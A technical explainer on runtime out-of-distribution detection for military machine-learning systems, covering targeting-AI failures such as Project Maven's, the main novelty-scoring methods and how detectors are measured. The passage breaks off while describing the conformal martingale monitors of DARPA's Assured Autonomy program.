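# Runtime out-of-distribution detection on military platforms

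## What a per-input novelty check is and why military systems need one

Runtime out-of-distribution detection is a safeguard for systems that rely on machine learning. A model such as an image classifier learns from a fixed set of examples, and its accuracy on a new input depends heavily on how closely that input resembles them. Inputs that resemble the examples are called in-distribution, and the rest are called out-of-distribution (OOD), or novel. An on-board novelty detector checks each input during operation and flags the novel ones, so that the system can withhold its answer, alert an operator or switch to simpler behaviour. The same problem arises in driverless cars and civil aviation, but it is more serious for military drones, vehicles, vessels and weapons because they often operate far from where their training data was collected.

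A US Air Force test, which Air Force Times dates to 2021, produced the kind of failure a per-input novelty check is meant to catch. An experimental target recogniser first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. The testers then had it search for several missiles in data from another sensor, which looked from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said in Defense One's article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* that the program was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. He called this "confidently wrong". Operators can discount results reported with low confidence, but they have no reason to recheck results reported at 90%.

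Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began applying computer vision to drone video in 2017, met a similar problem on a larger scale. Its models mark possible targets in live drone and satellite feeds with a yellow box on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough over desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine they could not recognise tanks, tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, or pick out objects in snow. Scores recovered only after staff collected new satellite images and the vendors retrained the models. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*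 (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses overnight retraining during the first weeks of the invasion.

Later Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, show a similar problem. Maven was roughly 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The Kyiv Independent, also citing Bloomberg, reports that the figures are for tanks and that the lowest is for snow. All of these figures measure accuracy without recording the models' confidence, so of these cases only the Air Force test directly documents confident error. Maven also missed some objects altogether. A novelty check on each boxed object cannot help with a tank that was never boxed, so something has to score the whole frame.

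The standard remedy is to collect more data, but in military work that is often impossible. As the Defense One article points out, developers can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from every angle far more easily than they can photograph Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested whether civilian data could fill the gap by running eight families of publicly available object detectors on 3,316 video frames from a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway, the latter partly under snow. Although the task was simplified to two classes, "person" and "vehicle", the best family only approached 30% average precision, a score that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. Small and half-hidden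 targets explain part of the low score, so it does not measure the effect of novelty alone.

Conditions also vary within one war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose image model on 289 vehicle images cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. The model classified 81% of the images correctly in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third. The researchers link these differences to video quality.

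Radar works at night and through cloud, but a familiar vehicle can still be a novel input to a radar classifier if the background is unfamiliar. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to tell 40 civilian vehicle models apart in radar images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from those scenes and 22.8% on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. The network had learned to rely heavily on the background. A version that received only the background, with the vehicle blanked out, still scored 75.6% on the training scenes. On the new scenes, a version that received only the vehicle scored 30.8%, compared with 22.8% for the one that received the whole image.

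### Why a classifier has no "none of these" answer

A typical classifier ends in a step named softmax. The network computes a raw score *z* for each class on its list, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(class i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The denominator adds up the same exponentials over every class on the list, so the probabilities always sum to one. Suppose a classifier has three classes, tank, truck and howitzer, and gives one object raw scores of 12, 9 and 9 and another 2, −1 and −1. Softmax gives both objects the same probabilities, including 91% for "tank", because only the differences between the scores matter. If a high raw score means a strong match, the first object looks a lot like a tank, while the second looks like nothing on the list and "tank" is just the least bad fit.

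Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, measured how often a simple confidence threshold accepts unknown objects as known. They built a classifier for 50 aircraft variants, gave it images of 50 other variants, and looked at the unknown aircraft that it classified with at least 90% confidence. With an older image encoder (the part of the network that turns pixels into features), the threshold accepted 48% of these. With a newer, stronger encoder it accepted 87%, even though the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly rose from 10% to 50%. The benchmark deliberately uses unknowns that resemble the known classes, which makes the task hard but realistic for somebody trying to tell one armoured vehicle from another.

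Shaya found a related effect in radar, where recognition depends on the depression angle, the angle at which the radar looks down. When no vehicle had training images within 45 degrees of the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%. When most vehicles had training images at the test angle, accuracy on the few that did not fell to 9.0%, and the network labeled most images of those few as one of the covered vehicles.

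Adding a class labelled "other" is an incomplete fix, because its training examples can only be things that somebody thought to collect, and the range of things nobody collected is far larger. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) raises this difficulty for open-set recognition, which aims to classify known objects while rejecting unknown ones. Some methods compute an "unknown" output without needing examples of unknown objects. OpenMax, one of the methods in *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025), in effect builds a novelty detector into the classifier's last layer. It averages the network's internal response to each known class and uses those averages to adjust the class scores and derive a score for "unknown".

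### From input to response

For each input, such as a video frame, a radar image or a crop around one object, the detector computes a novelty score, which is higher the less the input resembles the training data. Methods for computing it range from using the classifier's own confidence to measuring the distance from stored training examples. If the score exceeds a threshold that engineers chose beforehand, the detector raises a yes-or-no novelty flag, which triggers a response. The classifier may abstain (withhold its answer), or the system may alert an operator or switch to a fallback mode, a simpler behaviour that does not depend on the learned component. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. Even with a good score, a threshold set too low gives the operator too many alerts, and a correct flag is of little use if the platform has no safe behaviour to switch to.

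One way an input can be novel is covariate shift, in which the same kinds of object appear under changed conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines it as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Its example is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The paper traces such shifts to platform faults such as a blurred camera or a degrading sensor mount, to weather beyond what the designers anticipated, and to gaps where data was too dangerous or expensive to collect. Manson told The Wire China that even a drop of ocean spray can disrupt tracking on a vessel with only one camera.

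Semantic shift is the appearance of kinds of object that were absent from training, such as a new model of missile launcher. Every label the classifier can give such an object is wrong, whereas under covariate shift the right label is still available and the classifier may well choose it. Many real cases are hard to assign to one type. A tank without its turret could be a familiar object in poor condition or a new kind of object. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) counts novel attributes of known classes as semantic shift. Both shifts can also occur together, as when Maven's algorithms encountered new objects and new scenery in the Philippines.

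### Outside the design domain, unlike the training data, or likely to fail

"Out-of-distribution" often stands for several problems that need separate answers. Dario and colleagues divide them into three questions.

- Is the system outside its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is meant to work? A drone's ODD might specify daylight, a region and a maximum altitude. Most checks of this kind are rules applied to measured quantities, often from sensors other than the camera, and engineers can verify and certify them.
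- Is the input unlike the training data? A drone can respect every stated limit and still meet a vehicle or a type of ground that its training set lacked. Dario and colleagues reserve the term OOD for this case, inside the ODD, and want the check to use the input (plus any accompanying sensor data) without consulting the model.
- Will this particular model fail on this input? They call such inputs out-of-model-scope. A model can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly, and it can fail on familiar ones. Adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input almost imperceptibly to mislead the model, are a known source of errors on familiar-looking data.

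Hodge and colleagues make much the same distinctions using the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may fail to learn another sign because of the training settings the developers chose, which is a gap in the model itself.

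Most published "OOD" detectors belong under the third question in this scheme, because they use the classifier's internal features or its output. A flag from one of them could mean that the input was strange or that the model misread an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues would therefore grade these detectors on whether they catch wrong answers, and their runway-detection experiment places such a monitor after the model and the ODD and OOD checks before it. Their stricter terms have not replaced the common usage, and "novelty detector" here covers both detectors that use the model's features or output and those that use only the input. The distinction still matters when reading results, because someone deciding whether to trust a target label wants to know whether the label is wrong. Novelty is a rough proxy for that, and a detector that identifies novel inputs well can still miss many errors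 on familiar ones.

### Measuring a detector

The detection rate is the share of novel inputs that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so fewer false alarms generally mean more missed novel inputs.

Alert precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is what an operator looking at an alert cares about. It depends on the detector and also on how common novel inputs are. If a fraction π of inputs is novel, the detection rate is D and the false alarm rate is F, then

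alert precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Therefore, if D and F stay the same, a detector with a fixed threshold has lower precision on a routine patrol over familiar ground than in a place full of new equipment.

Researchers often report a single number instead, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or an assumption about how rare novel inputs are, so it is useful for comparing detectors. For the same reason, AUROC alone is not enough to predict how many false alarms a crew will face.

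All of these measures concern decisions about single inputs, whereas drift is a lasting change in the data a fielded model receives or in its performance. One strange vehicle should be flagged, but it may mean nothing for the next thousand objects. A lens that slowly clouds over may shift every score a little without pushing any past the threshold. Detecting drift therefore requires tracking scores, or the flag rate (the share of inputs flagged), over many inputs. The remedies also work on different timescales. A flag can change what a drone does with the object in front of it, while the retraining for Ukraine required new imagery and the vendors' help.

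### A surveillance drone as a running example

The following example uses invented numbers. A surveillance drone's classifier examines 2,000 objects per sortie, of which 40, or 2%, are novel. The drone's novelty detector has two threshold settings. The sensitive setting flags 90% of novel objects and 5% of familiar ones. The strict setting, which has the higher threshold, flags 60% of novel objects and 1% of familiar ones.

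## How a detector scores a single input

The drone's detector must give each object a novelty score before it can apply either threshold. This score can come from the classifier's output, its internal features, a separate model of normal inputs, or disagreement among several classifiers. The basic methods date from 2016 to 2022. Research in 2025 and 2026 has mainly corrected their weaknesses and applied them to features from much larger models.

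### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score uses the probabilities that the classifier already computes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took the highest class probability, known as the maximum softmax probability, and treated a low value as a sign of novelty. The novelty score is therefore

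s(x) = 1 − maxᵢ p(class i)

In the tank, truck and howitzer example, one object had raw scores of 12, 9 and 9, and the other had much weaker scores of 2, −1 and −1. Both sets of scores gave "tank" 91%, so both objects get a novelty score of 0.09.

Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading these probabilities as real confidence. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually received even higher confidence, and a detector only needs the ranking to be right. The ranking is less accurate when novel inputs are close to familiar ones. For a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 80% on tweets but only 61% on weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

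The energy score keeps the information that softmax throws away. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked directly with the raw scores *z*, which the literature calls logits:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The sum of the exponentials is the denominator of softmax. For logits of 12, 9 and 9 it is about 178,961, so the energy is −log(178,961) = −12.09. For logits of 2, −1 and −1 the energy is −2.09. The second object has the higher energy, so it now counts as more novel. Adding the largest logit to the energy removes this difference, because the result is the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability, which is the same for both objects (−12.09 + 12 = −2.09 + 2 = −0.09, the logarithm of 0.91).

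Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as trucks, ships and horses. The network's confidence was 1.0 on one of these photographs and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Implementers need to check the sign of the score, because novel inputs usually have the higher energy but Liu and colleagues apply their threshold to −E. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a recent tutorial, wrongly states that novel inputs usually have the lower energy, and a detector built on that statement would flag the familiar inputs.

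Energy is useful only if familiar inputs produce larger logits than novel ones. Ordinary training tends to have this effect, but it includes no novel inputs, so it doesn't directly constrain their energy. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared scores on 44 classifiers for ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At a 5% false alarm rate, softmax and energy both detected about 47% of novel images on average. On one classifier, a ResNet-50, energy detected 4%, while flagging images at random would have caught 5%. Any advantage of energy over softmax therefore depends on the network's training, and engineers have to check for it in each network.

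Both scores can also miss unusual inputs because of the network's shape. A classifier's last layer takes a list of numbers computed from the image, called features, and turns them into one logit per class. A common small network has 512 features and, for CIFAR-10, ten logits, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without altering any logit. An input could be unusual in all of those directions and still get an ordinary softmax or energy score.

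### Distance from the training data

Feature-distance scores look at the features themselves. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compared the features φ(x) of a new input with the average features of each known class. From the training set they computed a mean μ for every class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

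s(x) = min over classes c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives a deviation more weight in directions where familiar inputs vary little. Suppose a classifier has two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 3 units from the class mean along the first feature scores 3²/4 = 2.25. An input 1.5 units from the mean along the second feature scores 1.5²/0.25 = 9, so it counts as more unusual even though it is closer to the mean.

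Lee and colleagues showed that the method can add a new class by computing the class's mean and updating the covariance, without retraining the network. A military user might therefore need only a few dozen images of a newly fielded launcher to move it from "unknown" to "known", provided the network's existing features already distinguish it from other vehicles.

In the original experiments, the basic score detected only 55% of house-number images at a 5% false alarm rate, using a network trained on CIFAR-10. Detection rose to 96% when Lee and colleagues shifted each input slightly towards its nearest class before scoring and combined distances from several layers of the network. According to Müller and Hein, the field has since settled on the final features alone, although *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the earlier layers again.

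The formula's main weakness is its assumption that features form a Gaussian cloud around each class mean, with every cloud the same shape. Lee and colleagues justified this by pointing out that a classifier built on such clouds produces exactly the softmax formula. But a network can learn good softmax probabilities while its features form clouds of any shape. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on the features of each class and rejected the Gaussian assumption.

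Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. The system stores the features of the training images and scores a new input in three steps.

1. Compute the input's features and scale them to unit length, so that only their direction matters.
2. Measure the distance from this point to every stored point, which has been scaled in the same way.
3. Sort the distances and take the k-th smallest as the novelty score.

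With k = 1, a single mislabelled or unusual training image would make nearby inputs look familiar. A larger k means that an input looks familiar only if several training images are nearby. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for a similar dataset with 100 classes. They also found that nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly on a standard classifier's unscaled features, and that scaling them to unit length was essential.

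Which distance works better depends on the kind of novelty. On the same CIFAR-10 network, with the false alarm rate at 5%, the Mahalanobis score detected 91% of house numbers but about 17% of photographs of places, while the nearest-neighbour score detected 72% of the house numbers and 52% of the places. Both distances also depend on what the network has learned to represent. If nothing in the training task required it to represent missile tubes, a truck carrying them may have nearly the same features as an ordinary truck.

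### Reading a threshold off familiar data

A raw distance, such as 0.4, is meaningful only when compared with the usual distances between familiar inputs. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculation for nearest neighbours. The team, from a US Navy research centre, the Air Force Research Laboratory and a contractor, worked with radar images of military vehicles.

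To set the threshold, developers start with a reference set of *n* familiar images and a chosen false alarm rate α. They compute the distance from each reference image to its k-th nearest neighbour in the set and sort these distances from smallest to largest. The threshold is the distance at position (1 − α)n. With 10,000 reference images and a false alarm rate of 1%, it is the 9,900th distance, which leaves 100 reference images above it.

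Rainey and colleagues then checked the result on 10,000 more images of the familiar kind. Across four networks and three values of k, the detector flagged between 1.0% and 1.7% of them, close to the intended 1%. The slight excess may be because these images showed the vehicles from a slightly steeper angle than the training images.

The same method works for energy or any other score. It requires no examples of novel inputs, so it can't measure the detection rate. The false alarm rate it sets holds only for inputs like the reference set. If engineers build that set from clear summer imagery and the drone flies in haze, familiar vehicles will trigger more flags than planned. A system can also report the share of reference scores at least as high as the new one, instead of a yes-or-no answer. The conformal p-values used to judge streams of frames are based on this idea.

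### Feature length and large pretrained models

Müller and Hein investigated why the Mahalanobis score worked very well on some networks and badly on others that were just as accurate. They traced much of the difference to the length of the feature vector. If the features were Gaussian, their lengths would cluster tightly around one value, but in many networks the lengths varied widely both between classes and within them. The novelty score then rose with the length of the vector, whether or not the input was familiar.

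Plain black or single-colour images should be easy to reject, but they often passed as familiar because they contain so little variation that they barely activate the network and produce short feature vectors. A covered lens or dead sensor on a drone could plausibly have the same effect.

The correction, called Mahalanobis++, scales every feature vector to unit length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. It raised the average detection rate across the 44 classifiers from 57.5% to 65.1%, again at a 5% false alarm rate. Nearest neighbours averaged 51.1%. In a set of 17 tests with artificial images, the old score failed 5, 10 and 14 tests on three networks, and the new one failed none. Scaling did not improve detection for three of the 44 classifiers, two of which already had feature lengths that behaved roughly as the Gaussian assumption requires.

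The choice of network mattered at least as much as the choice of score. With Mahalanobis++, a ConvNeXtV2-B network trained only on ImageNet detected 62.5% of novel images. A version first trained on a larger collection with about 21,000 classes detected 79.0%, although its classification accuracy was only two percentage points higher. Müller and Hein also included classifiers built on CLIP and SigLIP, vision-language models trained on enormous numbers of captioned images. On the SigLIP classifier, softmax detected 54.5% of novel images and Mahalanobis++ detected 75.5%, so the features evidently contained information about novelty that the output did not show.

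These gains may not carry over fully to military sensors. The training data of a model trained on a vast range of photographs probably included many of the objects that a benchmark counts as novel, which may be why the model's features separate them well. The web has plenty of photographs of tanks taken from the ground, but far fewer thermal or radar images of tanks from above, and hardly any images of equipment that an adversary has kept hidden.

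### Modelling the input itself

All the scores so far depend on a classifier's view of the input. Another approach trains a separate model on familiar inputs alone and asks how well a new input fits it. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Its novelty score is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the input x and the rebuilt version x̂:

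s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

A network that must compress its inputs into a short code should learn the regularities of familiar inputs and rebuild anything else badly. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to maritime radar. The researchers trained a variational autoencoder, a probabilistic version of the same design, on sea-surface returns and receiver noise with no targets present. The network therefore rebuilds the return from a small vessel poorly. Here the novel input is the target the radar is looking for, and there is no classifier to protect. At equal false alarm rates, the method detected more targets than standard radar detectors, especially when the researchers first normalised each radar profile using statistics from neighbouring ones.

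Reconstruction error can be low even when an input is unfamiliar. It sums differences over the whole input, so an unfamiliar vehicle that covers 50 pixels of a large frame adds little to the total. A flexible autoencoder may also learn to copy almost anything, and smooth, empty images are easy to rebuild whether or not they are familiar.

A generative model can assign novel inputs a higher probability density, or likelihood, than familiar ones, even though likelihood seems a more principled score because novel inputs ought to be improbable. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports this result for Glow, a model trained on CIFAR-10. The paper measures likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464. Images of house numbers, which were absent from the training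 data and look nothing like CIFAR-10's horses or trucks, averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers.

The whole distribution of house-number likelihoods was shifted upwards, so the failure did not come from a few odd images. The researchers saw the same failure in two other kinds of generative model and with several other pairs of datasets. But a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods.

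An image can have high likelihood and yet be nothing like what the model usually sees. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would conclude that something was wrong, because ordinary sequences have about 600. For a simplified version of their model, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the likelihood gap between the two datasets by the means and variances of their pixel values and the curvature of the model's density. A drone's density model trained on cluttered towns might therefore assign higher likelihood to fog or open water than to another town.

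*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. This test fails when the likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR photographs likelihoods so typical of faces that the test could not reject them without also rejecting faces. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* illustrates another remedy, which is to divide an input's likelihood by its likelihood under a second, more general model. This cancels out whatever makes an image probable in general and leaves a measure of how well it fits the familiar data.

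### Disagreement among several networks

Networks that learn from the same examples should agree about inputs like those examples, but nothing in their training makes them agree on other inputs. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends training five networks on the full dataset, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averaging their probabilities. In the paper's experiments, giving each network a different random sample of the data, a common way to make ensembles more varied, made performance worse.

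One novelty score is the entropy H of the averaged probabilities, which is highest when they are spread evenly over the classes. A more specific one measures how much of that spread comes from disagreement. For M networks it is

s(x) = H(average of p₁ … p_M) − average of H(p₁) … H(p_M)

Suppose two networks each assign a blurred vehicle a 50% probability of being a tank and 50% of being a truck. For a second vehicle, one network assigns 98% to tank and the other assigns 98% to truck. The average prediction is 50% for each class in both cases, with an entropy of 0.69, but the disagreement score is zero for the blurred vehicle and 0.60 for the second. Disagreement can therefore distinguish an ambiguous view of something familiar from an input whose class the training data did not determine.

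The method fails when every network learns the same shortcut. Shaya's radar classifier relied heavily on the background, and five copies trained on the same two scenes would probably all do the same. They could then all give the same wrong answer. An ensemble of five also requires roughly five times the computation of one network, which is a serious drawback on a small drone.

### Training with sample outliers

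None of the scores above needs examples of novelty. Outlier exposure adds some. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers on the usual labelled images plus a large, varied collection of unrelated ones, and gave the network a different goal for each group:

loss = average over familiar images of [−log p(correct class)] + λ × average over outliers of [cross-entropy between equal probabilities and p]

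The first term trains the network to answer correctly. The second trains it to give every class the same probability on the outliers, which is 10% each with ten classes. The constant λ, which was 0.5 for images, sets the balance between the two terms. At run time the detector still uses the maximum softmax probability.

The hope is that a network that has learned to be unsure about many unrelated things will also be unsure about unrelated things it has never met. To test this, the researchers kept the outliers used in training separate from those used in testing. With detectors set to catch 95% of test outliers, the average false alarm rate for a CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. (Papers on this subject often report a figure called FPR95. Here it means the false alarm rate at 95% detection, whereas Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues use it for the share of novel inputs missed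 at a 5% false alarm rate, so the numbers are not comparable.)

Outlier exposure also reduced the tendency of generative models to assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. A model trained on CIFAR-10 did this so often with images of house numbers that its AUROC was 15.8%, far worse than guessing. Outlier exposure raised it to 75.8%.

Liu and colleagues adapted the method to energy. They penalised familiar images whose energy rose above one limit and outliers whose energy fell below another, which opens a gap between the energies of the two groups. Suitable limits depend on the scale of a network's logits. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant diseases, therefore set its limits from the energies its own trained classifier produced instead of reusing the published values.

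All of this assumes that the sample outliers teach something general about novelty. Hendrycks and colleagues found several ways for that to fail:

- **Artificial outliers.** When they made outliers by adding noise to familiar images, the network simply memorised the look of the noise. Images from a generative network also worked less well than real ones.
- **Too little variety.** CIFAR-10 images hardly helped a classifier for CIFAR-100, the similar dataset with 100 classes. In the opposite direction, going from 10 to 30 outlier classes brought a clear gain, and adding more than 50 brought almost none.
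- **Giveaway differences.** If some superficial cue separates the outliers from the familiar data, the network can learn the cue and nothing else.

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) adds that the method struggles when the familiar data are very diverse or the anomalies are subtle, and that random natural images were of little use for finding manufacturing defects. Military recognition is more like finding defects than telling horses from house numbers, because a new armoured vehicle may differ from a known one only in its turret. Training on photographs of kitchens and beaches is unlikely to teach a network to detect that difference. Ordinary photographs would be even less useful for radar, since the network could meet the training goal just by telling photographs from radar images.

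Hendrycks and colleagues also combined outlier exposure with an explicit "reject" class, which performed less well than a score computed from the ordinary classes.

### Why object detectors are harder to monitor

The methods above mostly assume one object per image and one answer per object. A drone's camera usually feeds an object detector, which finds objects in a wide frame, draws a box around each and labels it. Dario and colleagues note that very few novelty detectors exist for this task. They name three (VOS, SIREN and SAFE) and say that researchers have mostly adapted classification methods as baselines.

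When an object detector draws a box around something novel, a monitor can score the contents much as it would for a classifier. But each additional box is another chance for a false flag. If every frame contains 20 familiar objects, each with a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, about 18% of frames will have at least one false flag, assuming independent errors.

Novel objects are harder to catch when the detector draws no box around them. An object detector considers many candidate regions and discards those it rates as background. During training, everything unlabelled counts as background, which can include vehicles outside the chosen classes. The network may therefore have learned to ignore the kind of object that a novelty check should report.

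Scoring the whole frame can reveal that the drone is over unfamiliar terrain or that the lens is dirty, but a single small vehicle barely changes the features of a large scene. A frame-level flag also doesn't show an operator where to look. Lowering the confidence needed for a box would expose more of the discarded regions, but it would also put many more boxes around rocks and bushes.

Some monitors search directly for objects that the detector missed. Dario and colleagues describe one, by Rahman and colleagues, that searches for missed traffic signs. Another checks the detector's bounding boxes for implausible sizes and positions, labels that change from one frame to the next, and objects that disappear. If a tank has a box in ten consecutive frames and none in the eleventh, it is probably still there, although the eleventh frame alone would give no reason to think so. This check cannot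 help with an object that never had a box.

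## Judging a stream of frames: the monitors of DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

A camera delivers many frames a second, so scoring each frame on its own leads to frequent false alarms. At 20 frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of familiar frames raises a false alarm every five seconds on average. A single odd frame is often a fluke, but a run of them is more likely to reflect a real change in the scene, so a monitor can do better by accumulating evidence over time. Researchers at Vanderbilt University developed such a monitor for Assured Autonomy, a program of the US defence research agency DARPA.

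### The program, its teams and its trials

The program began with the problem that nobody can test an autonomous system in every situation it might meet. Sandeep Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing by the DARPA manager who led the program, cited a RAND Corporation estimate that traditional testing would take 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* web page, the goal was "continual assurance", in which engineers would make a provisional case for a system's safety at design time, then keep checking and updating it during operation. According to a University of Pennsylvania project page, *Integrated Static and Dynamic Approaches to High-Assurance for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, analysis before deployment gives guarantees that hold only under certain assumptions about the environment, and runtime monitoring helps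 ensure that those assumptions are true.

Phase 1 lasted 18 months and ended shortly before January 2020. That month, DARPA described trials on three platforms in *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020).

The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT Inc. worked with Boeing on aircraft that taxi themselves, using a flight simulator and a small test aircraft. Boeing's testbeds included a modified Cessna, according to Inside Defense. In the live trial, the software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped until it could continue safely. Collins Aerospace also used a Boeing taxiing platform to demonstrate switching away from a faulty learned component.

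On land, HRL Laboratories worked with the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center on a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle. The vehicle had to follow a planned path and avoid obstacles. HRL's software sorted laser-scanner points into ground and obstacles, and a monitor measured how far the system's behaviour departed from a mathematical model.

Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an autonomous undersea vehicle that inspected seafloor infrastructure without a map of the area. Vanderbilt also built a stand-in, a small mobile robot that moves much as an undersea vehicle does, according to the university's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* page.

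DARPA called all three trials successful but gave no detection rates or false alarm rates. Neema said that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment. Phase 2 was to cover more hazards, make the tools cope better with changes in the environment and improve the systems' responses.

The program's later phases are harder to trace. By May 2022 William Martin was the project lead, according to DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022). This short notice from the Pentagon's operational testing office restates the program's goal and reports no trials. According to the abstract of *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, the program released a toolbox to researchers and planned to release it through the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Cofer (2023), of Collins Aerospace, presented a mathematical check of a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which found that the aircraft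 did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. It is unclear whether that work was part of the program. There is no known public evidence that any of the program's monitors entered a fielded system.

### From novelty score to p-value

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built the Vanderbilt monitor in two versions, which differ in how they score a frame. Both start from a novelty score, which the researchers call a nonconformity score. The autoencoder version uses the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder. The distance version uses a method called deep support vector data description (SVDD), which trains a network φ to map familiar images as close as possible to a fixed point c. The novelty score is the squared distance from that point:

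s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

The network must have no bias terms, the constants that a layer normally adds to its output. With bias terms, the network could meet its training goal by mapping every image, familiar or not, to c.

Nearest-neighbour distance would have been simpler, but it was too slow. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) reports that it took about two seconds per frame with 8,160 stored images. The search compared raw images of about 150,000 values each, so a search over a few hundred features per image would be much faster.

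The monitor then converts the score into a conformal p-value by comparing it with the scores of a calibration set, a reference set of familiar images that the engineers kept out of training:

p = (calibration images that score at least as high as the new frame) / (all calibration images)

One of the experiments used 2,040 calibration images. If 20 of them score at least as high as the new frame, its p-value is 20/2,040, or about 0.01. The p-values of familiar frames should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 1% of them will be 0.01 or lower. This is true for any novelty score, although a poorly chosen one will also give novel frames p-values like those of familiar frames.

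This formula gives a p-value of zero when a frame scores higher than every calibration image, and a single zero would make the accumulated evidence infinite in the next step. The usual remedy is to count the new frame as a member of the calibration set by adding one to the top and bottom of the fraction. With 2,040 calibration images, the lowest possible p-value is then 1/2,041.

### Multiplying the evidence

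To combine p-values from several frames, the monitor uses a martingale, which works like a gambler's stake in a fair game. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the frames will be strange. Each frame multiplies the stake by a betting function, such as

f(p) = 0.5 × p^(−0.5)

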